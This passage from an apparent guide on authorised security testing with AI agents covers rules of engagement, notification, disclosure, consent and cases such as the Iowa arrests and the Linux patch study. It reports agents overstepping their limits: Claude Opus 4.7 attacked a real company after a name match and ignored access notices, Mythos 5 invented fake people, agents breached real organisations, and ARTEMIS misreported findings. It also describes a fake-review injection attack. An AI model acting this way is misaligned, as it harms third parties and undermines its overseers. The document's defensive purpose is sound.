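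The clause on authority probably mattered more. A branch of the state government gave the permission, but the courthouse was a county building, and there is no sign that anyone from the county had signed. Diaz calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch. He also writes that the testers had to keep the job secret from law enforcement for the results to be valid. One county official with authority over the building could have signed and kept the secret. If the county had refused, the testers could still have tested four other locations.

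On 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrests, the testers settled their wrongful arrest and defamation lawsuit against the county and Leonard for $600,000. The settlement didn't decide whether a state body can authorise a break-in at a county building, though De Mercurio and Wynn say it confirms that their work was authorised. The payment suggests that the county saw some risk of losing, but under the terms Diaz describes, the testers received the money in return for dropping the case.

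The Judicial Branch paid nothing under this settlement. Diaz blames it for distancing itself from the testers after the arrests, but says it has legal immunity. A client's signature can therefore give little protection to the testers who relied on it, which is a good reason for testers to check who controls a building or a network before they enter it. The testers also say that Iowa responded by severely restricting this kind of security testing.

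### AI agents on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports an authorised test of AI agents on the live computer science network of a large research university. The scope was 12 address ranges, seven reachable from the internet and five only through the university's private connection.

The researchers say the network had about 8,000 machines. The ranges they list contain 7,968 addresses, so they probably counted addresses, some of which may have had no machine.

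The researchers paid ten security professionals a flat fee of $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They compared the professionals with six existing agent set-ups and with ARTEMIS, an agent program they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor model assigns tasks to other agents and has a separate module check their findings. The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours each and counted only the first ten hours. The professionals and the agents all worked from the same kind of virtual machine, and the researchers gave the professionals accounts with a student's permissions.

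Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and for its severity, from 1 for a minor remark to 8 for a critical flaw.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
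| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but it was more likely than they were to report flaws that didn't exist. In one case, ARTEMIS reported logging in with a default password because the server had returned "200 OK", when the server had sent it back to the login page. It also broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers wouldn't load its page. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour to run, and the better version about $59.

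The scoring favored participants who exploited a flaw over those who only confirmed that it existed. Both got points for detecting the flaw, but the first also got full points for the difficulty of exploiting it, while the second lost a fifth of that amount. For a flaw with a detection score of 4 and an exploitation score of 6, the totals were 10 and 2.8, before adding the points for severity. This makes sense for measuring skill, but an ordinary client might prefer a tester who stops after confirming the flaw.

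The researchers forbade contact with systems not on the list, including other parts of the university's network, its suppliers and its cloud providers. They also banned phishing and other ways of tricking people, and anything that could take a service down, permanently damage or delete data, or lock people out of their accounts. The professionals could restart a machine if an attack required it, but had to tell their contact if a service didn't come back. If an action seemed more likely to do harm than good, they had to pause and ask.

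The agents' prompt included many of the same limits. It listed the address ranges, and the agents had to identify disruptive attacks without triggering them and keep everything they collected on the test machine. They could also make large numbers of login attempts "within reason", which left them to decide what was reasonable. ARTEMIS wrote further instructions for each of its sub-agents and checked whether findings were in scope, but by the time an agent could report an out-of-scope finding, it had already touched the system.

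As further safeguards, a member of the research team watched each agent's session throughout, and the university's IT staff monitored the network. The watchers were computer science students with security experience, and the IT department had trained them. They could stop an agent in three independent ways: by killing its program, shutting down the machine it ran on, or cutting that machine's network connection. Cutting the connection would work even if the machine had stopped responding to commands.

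The researchers saw no out-of-scope or unsafe activity, and they published after the university had fixed all the flaws. An ethics board had approved the study, and the university's published disclosure policy gave the participants legal protection. These safeguards, along with the detailed scope, live monitoring and stop controls, make the study a good model for an authorised test.

The study is weaker evidence that agents stay in scope. Only five agent runs produced any findings, and they used models from 2025, which were less capable than the ones that broke into real organisations in 2026. The IT staff also knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this removed realistic defences, so the scores don't measure how far an agent would have got against staff who were trying to stop it.

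Two of the existing agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, but ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and had no refusals. A client therefore can't rely on a model's refusals to limit the test, because a different program or prompt may remove them.

### How an agent differs from a human tester

The university study treated agents much like human testers, and both do need permission from the right person, a list of systems and someone to call. But rules of engagement are written for people who will read them, understand what the client meant and ask when something is unclear.

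A human tester who breaks into a server and finds an unfamiliar company's name on it will usually stop and make a phone call. When Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, it treated the match as permission to attack. People misread agreements too, as in Iowa, where the client and the testers disagreed about what theirs meant. But human testers could lose their careers and possibly their freedom, which gives them a strong reason to check that an agent lacks. An agent also can't sign an agreement. Happe and colleagues argue that the person who delegates work to an agent remains responsible for its foreseeable actions, so that person should sign.

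An agent may also act faster than a supervisor can follow. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and about three on average. If eight sub-agents each issued a command every ten seconds, and the supervisor needed 30 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the run, the sub-agents would issue 24 more commands in that time. The supervisor would also have eight streams of activity to read, and so would be less likely to notice the mistake at all.

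Another difference is that an agent can choose its next target without consulting anyone. When a scan turned up something notable, ARTEMIS immediately sent a sub-agent to investigate. This immediate follow-up is one of its strengths; one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and then forgot to go back to it. But if a scan turns up a machine outside the scope, an attack could begin before a person has seen the result.

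When the tester is an AI agent, it can change during the test. Happe and colleagues describe a case in which a developer builds sound safeguards into a hacking agent, and someone later switches the agent to a more capable model that gets around them. Rules of engagement normally name the human testers. For an agent, they should name the model, its version and its tools, and require new approval for any change.

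These differences affect several parts of the agreement.

The network should enforce the scope. The firewall's rules can be generated from the list of addresses that the client signs, so that the two match. Someone should confirm on the day of the test that the client still controls each address, because cloud providers can reassign an address to another customer. The prompt should still contain the scope, and the harness can repeat it during a long run, since Anthropic's experiments showed that reminders soon lose some of their effect.

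A person should approve any action that the team can't undo, such as deleting data, changing passwords or sending messages to anyone outside the test. Restarting a service should also need approval because the service may not come back, even though the professionals in the university study could restart services on their own judgement. Happe and colleagues warn that people who rely heavily on an AI system may approve destructive actions because they trust its judgement over their own. The list of actions that need approval should therefore be short enough that requests are unusual, and the supervisor should see the exact command instead of the agent's summary of it.

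The supervisor must be able to stop the run without asking permission, and the run should stop automatically if the supervisor's connection fails. Limiting the number of sub-agents, or the commands per minute, keeps the run slow enough for a person to follow. These limits reduce the speed that makes agents attractive, but a client with a live network will probably accept a test that takes two days instead of one.

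If the agent uses a commercial model, the clause on data should also cover which company runs the model and how long that company keeps the data it receives. The agent sends the company much of what it reads, which can include passwords and customer records from the client's systems. If the client doesn't accept this, the team can run a model on its own computers.

Finally, a human tester can always phone someone, but an agent needs a built-in way to ask questions and a working way to give up, which the agent in Anthropic's January incident lacked.

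### A sample scope clause

This clause is for an agent that tests a fictional shop's internal network. The addresses belong to a range that internet standards reserve for examples. The team would attach the schedule, the contact list and the rules for handling data.

> The agent may connect only to addresses 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.127, except 192.0.2.40, the payroll server. It must treat every other system as someone else's property, whatever the system's name or contents suggest. A firewall outside the agent's control enforces these address limits, and before the run the test team will try to reach other addresses from the agent's machine and confirm that every attempt fails. The agent may scan the permitted systems and exploit flaws only as far as necessary to prove access. It may make one login attempt per account per hour and run no more than two sub-agents at a time. It needs the supervisor's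 approval each time it wants to change or delete data, create an account, change a password, restart a service, upload code or send a message, and it must treat no reply as a refusal. The supervisor watches the whole run and may stop it for any reason. The run halts automatically if the agent tries to reach a forbidden address or if the supervisor or the monitoring software loses its connection, and only the people who signed this document may restart it. If the agent can't complete the task within these limits, it must report this and end the run, and the test team will accept that as a valid result. This permission covers only the model version and tools in the attached list, and any change needs new signatures from the shop and from the owner of any other system in scope.

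## Notifying system owners before, during and after a test

Rules of engagement can take weeks to negotiate, and a researcher who wants to study a few hundred websites will probably never get all the owners to sign them. A notice is easier because it doesn't require anyone's agreement. The researcher can send it before the test, include it in the test traffic, or send it afterward, though the owner can do less with a notice that arrives later.

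### What an advance notice contains

An administrator who sees strange traffic wants to know who is sending it, what they are doing, when they will stop, and how to make them stop sooner. A useful notice gives them this information in advance. In this example, a fictional research team wants its shopping agent to read the public pages of a live shop.

> We study AI shopping agents at the university named below. On Tuesday 9 March, between 10:00 and 16:00, our agent will read up to 200 public product pages on your site, at most one every ten seconds. It will not log in, post anything or place an order. All its traffic will come from 198.51.100.20. You can opt out by replying by 5 March. You can also call Ana Ruiz at any time during the test, and she will stop it at once. To check who we are, you can call the university's switchboard, whose number is on its website.

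Knowing the date lets the shop back up its database and postpone a software update that might cause confusion during the test. The shop can use the limits on speed and actions to judge how much could go wrong.

The shop's staff can use the network address to work out whether suspicious activity comes from the test or from a real attacker, which is called deconfliction. If they see a burst of failed logins at 11:00, they compare the source with the address in the notice and call Ruiz, who checks the agent's log. She stops the agent if it is responsible. Otherwise, the shop has a real attacker to deal with and has lost only a few minutes. The staff have to call even when they expect a test, because they may otherwise ignore a real attack, assuming it is part of the exercise.

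Deconfliction also depends on a complete address list, which is harder to guarantee for an agent than for a person. AISI's agents used Tor and public tunnelling services, so some of their activity would have come from addresses the team could not have listed in a notice. The team should force all the agent's traffic through the listed address and block every other route.

An attacker could also send a notice, such as "Please ignore odd traffic on Tuesday", to disguise a break-in, so the owner should confirm the sender's identity through a phone number or web page found independently. The researcher should send the notice privately, because attackers could use a public announcement to time a break-in for the day of the test.

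The chance to refuse matters only if the notice arrives early enough for the right person to read it and the researcher will respect the answer. A message on Monday evening about a test on Tuesday morning gives the owner little choice. The example notice is sufficient only because reading public pages slowly is close to what any visitor does. If the team wanted to plant a review containing a hidden instruction, it would have to replace the line about opting out with a promise not to start without written agreement.

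### What silence means

Two experiments from 2016 suggest that most unsolicited security messages never reach anyone who can act on them, so silence after a notice usually doesn't mean that the system owner tolerates the test.

For *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) drew on a set of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites and sent 35,832 reports of flaws. Only 2,064 of the reports (5.8%) got through. Owners who read a report fixed the flaw about 40% of the time, but 74.5% of the web applications were still exploitable after a month.

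In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Frank Li, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues warned thousands of network operators about problems such as industrial control systems exposed to the public internet. They varied the recipient, the level of detail and the language. Detailed messages sent directly to the contact in a network's registration record worked best. Most recipients still took no action, many of the others fixed only part of the problem, and reminders made no difference. Most replies were positive, so annoyance doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

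These were bulk warnings about existing flaws, sent ten years ago, and a researcher who writes personally to one company's security team should do much better. But when so few owners read a notice, a researcher can infer little from silence. Suppose that half of all owners would refuse a certain test, and that every owner who reads the notice and would refuse writes back to say so. At a reach of 5.8%, 1,000 notices produce 58 readers and 29 refusals. Of the 971 owners who don't reply, 942 never saw the notice, and about 471 of those would have refused. So about 49% of the silent owners are against the test, compared with 50% of all owners.

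A good contact list helps but isn't enough. If a researcher notifies 1,000 owners and 80% read the notice, 400 might refuse and 600 stay silent. If the owners who missed the notice would have refused at the same rate as those who read it, 100 of the silent owners would have refused. Testing all 600 silent owners' systems would then mean testing one in six against the owner's wishes. The true share would be higher, because some people who read the notice and object will be too busy to answer, need to ask a lawyer first, or assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

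If the system owner doesn't reply to the notice, a researcher may still decide to proceed when the test is harmless enough not to need permission. The researcher should then be able to justify the test by its harmlessness, without relying on the notice.

### Telling only some of the people

Notifying people can spoil a test if their behaviour is part of what the researcher wants to measure. For example, the IT staff in Lin and colleagues' university study were warned in advance and did not put up their usual defence.

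Penetration testers choose whom to tell about a test. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish overt testing, which the organisation's IT staff know about, from covert testing, which is done without the staff's knowledge but with senior management's full permission. Overt testing is cheaper and less risky, but covert testing gives a better picture of everyday security because the staff aren't on special alert.

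In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a formal procedure for covert tests on the live systems of banks and similar firms. The firm first appoints a small control team, which manages the test and keeps it secret from the rest of the staff. Specialists then research which attackers the firm is likely to face, and a red team imitates them for several weeks while the firm's defenders carry on as normal. Afterwards the defenders learn what happened and review the attack with the red team.

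The control team keeps the test safe. If the defenders escalate an alert, the control team can find out whether the red team caused it and pause the test before anybody shuts down a payment system or calls the police. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a working login, so the test can move to the next stage.

Leg-ups could be particularly useful for AI agents, since most of Anthropic's incidents began when an agent got stuck. If a person could supply what the agent was missing, or declare that stage finished, the agent would have one less reason to look elsewhere.

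The same arrangement would suit the shopping test if the team wanted to know whether the shop's moderators catch a malicious review. The head of security and one senior colleague would approve the test and be reachable by phone, and the moderators would hear about it afterwards. The shop's agreement would cover the moderators because they work for the shop. Whether the shop may also agree on behalf of shoppers, who don't work for it, is a separate question.

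Keeping a test secret from defenders has some drawbacks even when the organisation has given permission. Defenders may work through the night on an attack that turns out to be an exercise, and they may be slower to believe the next alert. If nobody at the organisation knows about the test, it is an intrusion, even if the researchers mean well.

### Notice that travels with the traffic

Some research reaches too many systems for anyone to write to the owners beforehand. The usual example is internet-wide scanning, in which a program tries to contact every address on the internet to see which ones answer. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) made this much easier with ZMap, a scanner that could cover the whole IPv4 address space, the roughly four billion addresses that most of the internet then used, in under 45 minutes from one computer.

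Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman couldn't give advance notice on that scale, so they made the source and purpose of their scans easy to find. They recommended giving the scanning machine a name that shows its purpose and putting a web page at its address to explain the research. Anyone who noticed the traffic could then look up its source, find the page and ask to be excluded. They also recommended honouring such requests promptly, scanning no more often than necessary, and spreading out the traffic so that it doesn't overload anyone. After about 200 scans in a year, requests from owners had removed 0.11% of the address space. The figure may be low because most owners tolerated the scans, or because most never noticed them.

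Letting owners opt out after the first contact is acceptable for a scan because that contact does almost no harm. A typical probe is a single small message sent to check whether a service is listening. The same approach works for an AI agent that only reads public pages at a modest speed, but not for one that tries passwords or posts comments, because the owner could object only after the harm was done.

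Agents that browse the web can identify themselves with existing tools. A program that requests a web page normally sends a line of text, called the user agent, that names it. A research agent could use this line to give the project's name and the address of a page that explains the test and lists a contact. Anyone can put a false name in the line, so proof of identity requires a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Websites can also use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay out of certain pages.

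The gateway should label web requests after they leave the agent's machine, so that the agent can't remove the label. An agent that invents fake people, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, could also leave out a label it was told to add. The gateway should also enforce opt-outs. In Anthropic's re-runs, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes ignored a notice forbidding access, but blocking the address would have stopped it.

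People who receive an email from the agent, or read its comment on a code-sharing site, won't see a label on its web requests. If a test lets the agent send or post messages, the team can have the harness add a line to each one stating that an AI wrote it as part of a research project and giving a contact.

Openly labelling a research agent can also change the results. A shop that recognises the agent may block it or show it cleaner pages than other visitors see. The team can measure this effect on its own copy of the site by running the agent with and without the label. On a live site, the team may have to accept some distortion.

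However an agent is labelled, someone has to monitor the inbox for reports about it. According to National Law Review, the American agencies' October guidance includes "inbound reporting channels" among the preparations operators should make. The student who spotted the malicious code in AISI's incident could warn only the project's maintainer. If the code had included a working contact at AISI, he could have reached someone able to end the run.

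### Where advance notice fails

When an agent chooses its targets during a run, the team has no list of owners to notify beforehand. Anthropic's research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Even with a complete list in advance, at perhaps five minutes per target, looking up and messaging the owners would take one person 750 hours, or almost 19 weeks of full-time work. By comparison, the longest of Anthropic's incident runs involved about 34 hours of activity.

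Software could send the messages much faster, but it wouldn't ensure that owners read them. At the rate Stock and colleagues found, 9,000 automatic notices would reach about 520 owners. The agent could also be instructed to wait for the owner's answer before approaching each new target. That would work for a handful of targets, but a team that can make the agent wait can also keep it away from strangers' systems.

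Some projects have no suitable contact even when the researcher knows who made them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested five open-source agents that operate a smartphone by looking at screenshots. They found that a malicious app could, for example, show the agent text too faint for a person to see. They tested on their own devices, so they didn't need to warn anyone else beforehand, but the developers needed to know about the flaws.

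Zhang and colleagues first contacted companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, which run security response centres, but open-source research projects didn't fall clearly within the centres' remit. The projects' GitHub pages had no channel for confidential security reports either, so the researchers used the projects' public contacts and outside reporting services, with a 90-day deadline "where feasible". They accept that some flaws may stay unfixed because the maintainers don't respond or have abandoned the project.

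Attackers can also read a report sent through a public contact channel, so it is safer to ask for a private address first and send the details there. However, Frank Li and his colleagues found that messages that included the details got the best response. A vague email from a stranger about a security problem looks a lot like a scam. As a compromise, a researcher can name the affected component and the likely harm in the first message but leave out the steps for reproducing the attack.

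Advance notice can reveal a flaw before the test. If researchers tell an AI company that next week they will test whether white text on a white background can hijack its agent, they have more or less described the attack. The company may then fix the flaw before the test, which is good for its users but leaves the researchers without a measurement. The researchers can avoid this by testing their own copy of the agent first and then reporting the finding.

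### Disclosure to AI vendors

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and giving the vendor time to fix it before publication. This delay, called an embargo, is commonly 90 days. It protects users from attackers who read research papers, and its deadline discourages vendors from postponing the repair indefinitely.

Zendel, Levy and colleagues show how this can work for AI products in *Voluntary Servitude* (2026). On pages they had built, they posted fake reviews in which a customer warned of a serious hazard at a rival business and recommended the attacker's. The reviews gave the agents no orders, but the agents often ruled out the honest businesses for safety reasons and chose the attacker's. The attack worked in 60.4% of cases, close to the 66.0% for hidden instructions, and two commercial detectors let most of the reviews through.

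The attack affected several kinds of product, so one vendor's fix wouldn't have been enough. Before releasing any materials, Zendel and colleagues notified the vendors of all six models they had tested, four AI browsers, and the two detectors. Each notice started a 90-day embargo, which the researchers extend if a vendor is working on a fix. They are withholding the full set of attack reviews until the embargo ends, and will then release it only on request.

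They also sent each vendor a defence, a single instruction to the agent not to reject a business over a safety claim unless independent sources support it. In a test with three models, the instruction cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. The paper includes the full instruction, so anyone who runs an agent can use it without waiting for the vendors. It may be less effective against an attacker who knows the rule and spreads the same false claim over many accounts, but the researchers didn't test this.

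A flaw of this kind fits poorly with the traditional 90-day embargo. An ordinary software bug usually has a definite repair, and the researcher can check that it works. A model's susceptibility to frightening reviews comes from its training, and the vendor may only be able to make the attack less likely to succeed. When the embargo ends, the product may be only partly fixed, and the researcher has to judge whether publishing the full attack would still do more harm than good. Supplying a tested defence with the report makes that decision easier.

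The experiment needed little advance notice because the AI browsers read a page that the researchers hosted on their own domain. The page listed invented businesses, so no real tour operator could lose a customer. Each browser also handled only 20 requests per attack. The vendors learned of the flaw afterwards.

### Reporting an incident to the people it affected

Coordinated disclosure covers flaws that a researcher has found in someone's product. But if a test goes wrong and the researcher's own agent has been inside someone's system, the owner needs to know within hours.

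The American agencies devote three of their ten practices to reporting. National Law Review explains that operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. Under this practice, OpenAI would notify the Modal Labs customer as well as Hugging Face.

Operators should also give the affected party's security staff a timeline and transcripts. A transcript lists the agent's commands in order, so the staff can compare them with their own logs and find what the agent changed. The operator has to remove any passwords or personal data from other victims before sharing it.

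Lawyers may slow notification down. A law firm's article in National Law Review advises companies to consider running incident investigations under a lawyer's direction, so that the reports stay confidential in a later court case. A company that follows this advice can still give the victim the raw transcript promptly, because the victim needs the facts more than the company's analysis.

The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as uninstructed, and the agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions. This leaves a gap, because the definition excludes a break-in by an agent following instructions on a malicious web page. An instructed break-in and an uninstructed one look the same to the company, so an operator would be wise to notify it in either case.

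In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga complains that NIST's guidance is for organisations that train and test agents, although many of the summer's victims did neither. He is also concerned about delay. By his account, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Organisations typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days, so Australia would have had six days left to save the evidence, and the three companies' logs would have been gone for about a month.

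If the victim's logs are gone, the only remaining record may be the one kept by the organisation whose agent did the damage. The American agencies ask operators to keep tamper-resistant logs, which helps, but the victim still has to trust them. TechRadar's contributor advises organisations to treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim rather than evidence, and to make sure an AI company can find and contact them. They can do the latter by publishing a security contact on their website and having somebody check it, which would also have made things easier for Zhang and colleagues.

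Prompt notice also depends on the tester knowing which runs a fault affected. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an SC Media commentary for organisations that buy AI evaluations, argues that the contract should let a customer find out, months later, whether its runs used a set-up later found to be faulty. The evaluator would need to record which version and configuration it used for every run, and who approved them. Such records would have been useful last summer because Irregular's faulty task affected several customers.

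Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop also saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and each vendor's responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such terms can't help an outsider whose server an agent attacks, because the outsider has no contract with anyone involved.

### Reporting near misses

Many failures harm nobody, such as when an agent tries to break into a real company but a firewall blocks it. The American agencies call this a "near-miss", an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They invite operators to report near-misses voluntarily to NIST's AI centre and its counterpart at the NSA. The reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why. The Vanguard USA adds that operators should tell the public as early as feasible where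 appropriate.

Near misses matter because they are more common than breaches and often have the same causes. If the first developer to see an agent target the real company named in Irregular's task had told the others, they could have changed the name.

NIST's slides from the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society so that everyone can learn. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body. An operator could do both diligently and still not inform the owner of the damaged system, so someone should have the specific job of telling the owner.

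MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine what guidance on reporting and information sharing needs to cover for AI incidents, including how to pass on technical evidence.

Britain is considering legally binding rules. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten the security duties of essential services and some of their suppliers. He wants the changes to cover "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The official announcement was more tentative. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarises it as a promise to explore strengthening the Bill and to look at how organisations could report near misses.

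Current rules require a report only when an incident has done harm, according to Mondaq's March article *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament*. The Bill would extend this to incidents capable of doing harm, with a first report due within 24 hours and a full one within 72. But these duties fall on the organisations that suffer the incident, such as hospitals, energy companies and data centres. A hospital can report an attempted intrusion, but it usually can't tell that the intruder was an AI agent looking for a flag in a capture-the-flag exercise.

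Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made much the same criticism of the October plans. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she said that incident reporting was still only under consideration and might apply to the "victims" rather than to AI companies. AI companies hold most of the information about near misses, because a well-run test leaves no trace on anyone else's system when the firewall works. A rule that doesn't bind them would therefore miss most of the useful cases.

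The government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents a week after Narayan's speech. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, so who must report probably won't be settled soon. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

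The Bill would also require technology providers to tell their customers about significant incidents. If an AI test broke into a hosting company, the company might have to explain the breach to its customers, and it would need the tester's timeline to do so properly.

### What a late notice can repair

Late notice is most useful when the damage is ongoing. An owner who learns of a break-in can change stolen passwords, remove a program that an agent left behind and warn customers. The owner can also stop looking for an unknown attacker, which Hugging Face could have done days earlier if OpenAI had recognised its own agents sooner.

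Other losses are permanent. Claude Opus 4.7 read the personal data of a company's users, and the company can't make that data private again. A later notice can't return the hours a volunteer maintainer spent arguing with an AI agent, or restore a deleted account that nobody backed up. Advance notice would have prompted a backup. An owner who would have refused the test has also lost the chance to do so, which matters even when the test did no damage. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said after the summer's incidents that relying on after-the-fact detection alone "will not be enough".

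A late notice should contain more than an early one. The owner needs the time of every action, a list of the accounts and files that the agent created, and an exact description of the data it took. The tester should say who has seen that data, including the company that runs the model, and confirm in writing when the last copy has been deleted. The notice should also include the name of someone who will answer the owner's questions.

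## Whose consent a test needs

An online shop can agree to a test of its own AI assistant, but the assistant may hold customers' addresses and be able to email sellers, and neither group works for the shop. Suppose researchers test whether instructions hidden in a seller's message can make the assistant reveal other people's orders. The shop built the assistant on another company's model and runs it on rented servers, so the test involves at least six parties.

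| Party | What it can agree to | What it can't agree to for others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Attempts to get round the model's safeguards | Access to the shop's accounts or its customers' data |
| The shop, which deploys the assistant | Attacks on its own settings and tools, with its staff involved | Attacks on the developer's or host's systems, or harm to customers |
| Host | Test traffic on the servers it rents out | Access to what the shop stores on them |
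| User | Researchers reading the user's own conversations | Use of what those conversations reveal about anyone else |
| Person whose data the assistant holds | Exposure of that person's own record | Exposure of another person's record |
| Stranger the assistant can email | Receiving a test message | Messages to other strangers |

The developer, the shop and the host are organisations with contracts and contact addresses, so researchers can ask all three. The others are much harder to ask. For example, if a customer sends her brother a birthday present, the assistant holds his address even though he has never used the shop and may not know it exists.

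### The Menlo Report

*The Menlo Report* (Kenneally and Dittrich, 2012) adapted the ethics of medical and behavioural research to computing. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences and found that four of the conferences refer to the report.

The report has four principles. Respect for persons means that people take part voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to, and that researchers also consider people the research affects but does not study. Beneficence means weighing the likely harms and benefits for everyone involved. Justice means sharing the burdens fairly and not choosing subjects because they are convenient. Respect for law and public interest means checking which laws apply, being open about methods and taking responsibility for the results.

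Kenneally and Dittrich accept that a platform's owner may sometimes consent on behalf of its customers, if asking each customer is impractical and the risk is minimal. On this view, the shop could agree to a test that makes its assistant a little slower for everyone, but not to one that might reveal where customers live.

A clause in the shop's terms of service does little to show that customers consent to a test. Informed consent requires that people receive notice, understand it and choose freely, and few customers read the terms closely enough to understand them. Consent to one research purpose also doesn't extend to another. A customer who lets the shop use her chats "to improve our services" hasn't agreed to let outsiders attack the assistant that stores them.

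Researchers can sometimes go ahead without prior consent. Under the Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, an ethics board may waive consent if the study meets four conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The waiver won't harm their rights or welfare.
3. The researchers couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver.
4. The subjects receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

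When an ethics board waives consent, it often requires researchers to tell people later that they were part of a study and to destroy their data if they ask. If the study deceived people, the board may also require a debriefing, in which the researchers explain the deception. A waiver doesn't remove the legal risk of entering a system without its owner's permission.

The third condition is often the hardest for an AI test to meet. The researchers in the shop example could fill the assistant's database with invented customers, so they can't claim they needed real ones. The fourth condition requires good records, because a team can explain a test only to the people it knows were affected.

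Kenneally and Dittrich judge whether a risk is minimal by comparing it with what people experience in ordinary computer use. In their example, a researcher runs live malicious software that could accidentally infect other people's computers. They want the board to consider that such infections happen every day and to weigh the risk against the value of understanding the software. The comparison seems fair for an agent that might send a stranger one odd email, but too generous for one that might break into a stranger's database, because criminals do that every day too and the same argument would excuse almost anything.

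A sandboxed test of hacking ability has no human subjects unless something goes wrong, so it may never reach an ethics board. Kenneally and Dittrich suggest that reviewers ask whether research could harm people, not only whether people are its subjects. They also want researchers to prepare for low-probability, high-impact harms, for example by listing whom to notify. By that standard, a team about to give a capable agent an internet connection should ask for an ethics review even if it doesn't plan to involve any people.

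EPIC (2012), a US privacy group, objected that the principles were non-binding and unenforceable and gave individuals few rights, and urged the department to follow federal privacy law instead. The first two objections were fair, since the report deliberately recommends no means of enforcement. Conferences have since supplied one by reserving the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. But that threat matters little to a company that doesn't want to publish there, and the Common Rule generally doesn't bind a company that pays for its own tests.

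### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a stranger could slip a security flaw into Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can email the Linux developers a proposed change, called a patch. Maintainers, some of them volunteers, review it and decide whether to accept it.

A serious flaw often needs several conditions at once. Wu and Lu looked for places in the Linux code where all but one of the conditions already existed. They wrote small patches that fixed a real but minor bug while adding the missing condition, and called these "hypocrite commits". They used false names to send maintainers three of these patches, each changing fewer than five lines. If a maintainer approved a patch, they planned to point out the flaw immediately, ask the maintainer not to use the patch, and supply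 a correct version. They said none of the flawed patches entered the Linux code.

Wu and Lu didn't consult the university's ethics board beforehand because they didn't think they were doing research on people. When they did apply, the board agreed and gave them an exemption letter. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains data through interaction or intervention, or obtains identifiable private information. Wu and Lu argued that they were studying the patching process and not individual maintainers, but that process consists largely of maintainers reading emails and deciding whether to trust them.

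The dispute escalated in April 2021, when another member of Lu's group sent the developers poor-quality patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took them for a continuation of the experiment and banned contributions from the university. The group said the patches came from an unrelated project. Kroah-Hartman wrote that the community did not appreciate being experimented on. Other developers objected that the study had wasted reviewers' time and abused the trust that lets newcomers contribute.

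In an open letter, the researchers apologised for not finding a way to consult the community. They said they hadn't asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout for flawed patches. They defended the work's purpose, which was to draw attention to a weakness in how open-source projects accept code.

The university suspended this line of research, and the researchers withdrew their paper, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had already accepted. Linux developers re-examined 435 changes from people at the university and found most of them correct, but 39 still needed repair. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid patch in the original experiment. The maintainers spent very little time on the patches themselves. Most of the work came later, when the developers no longer knew which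 of the university's other contributions they could trust.

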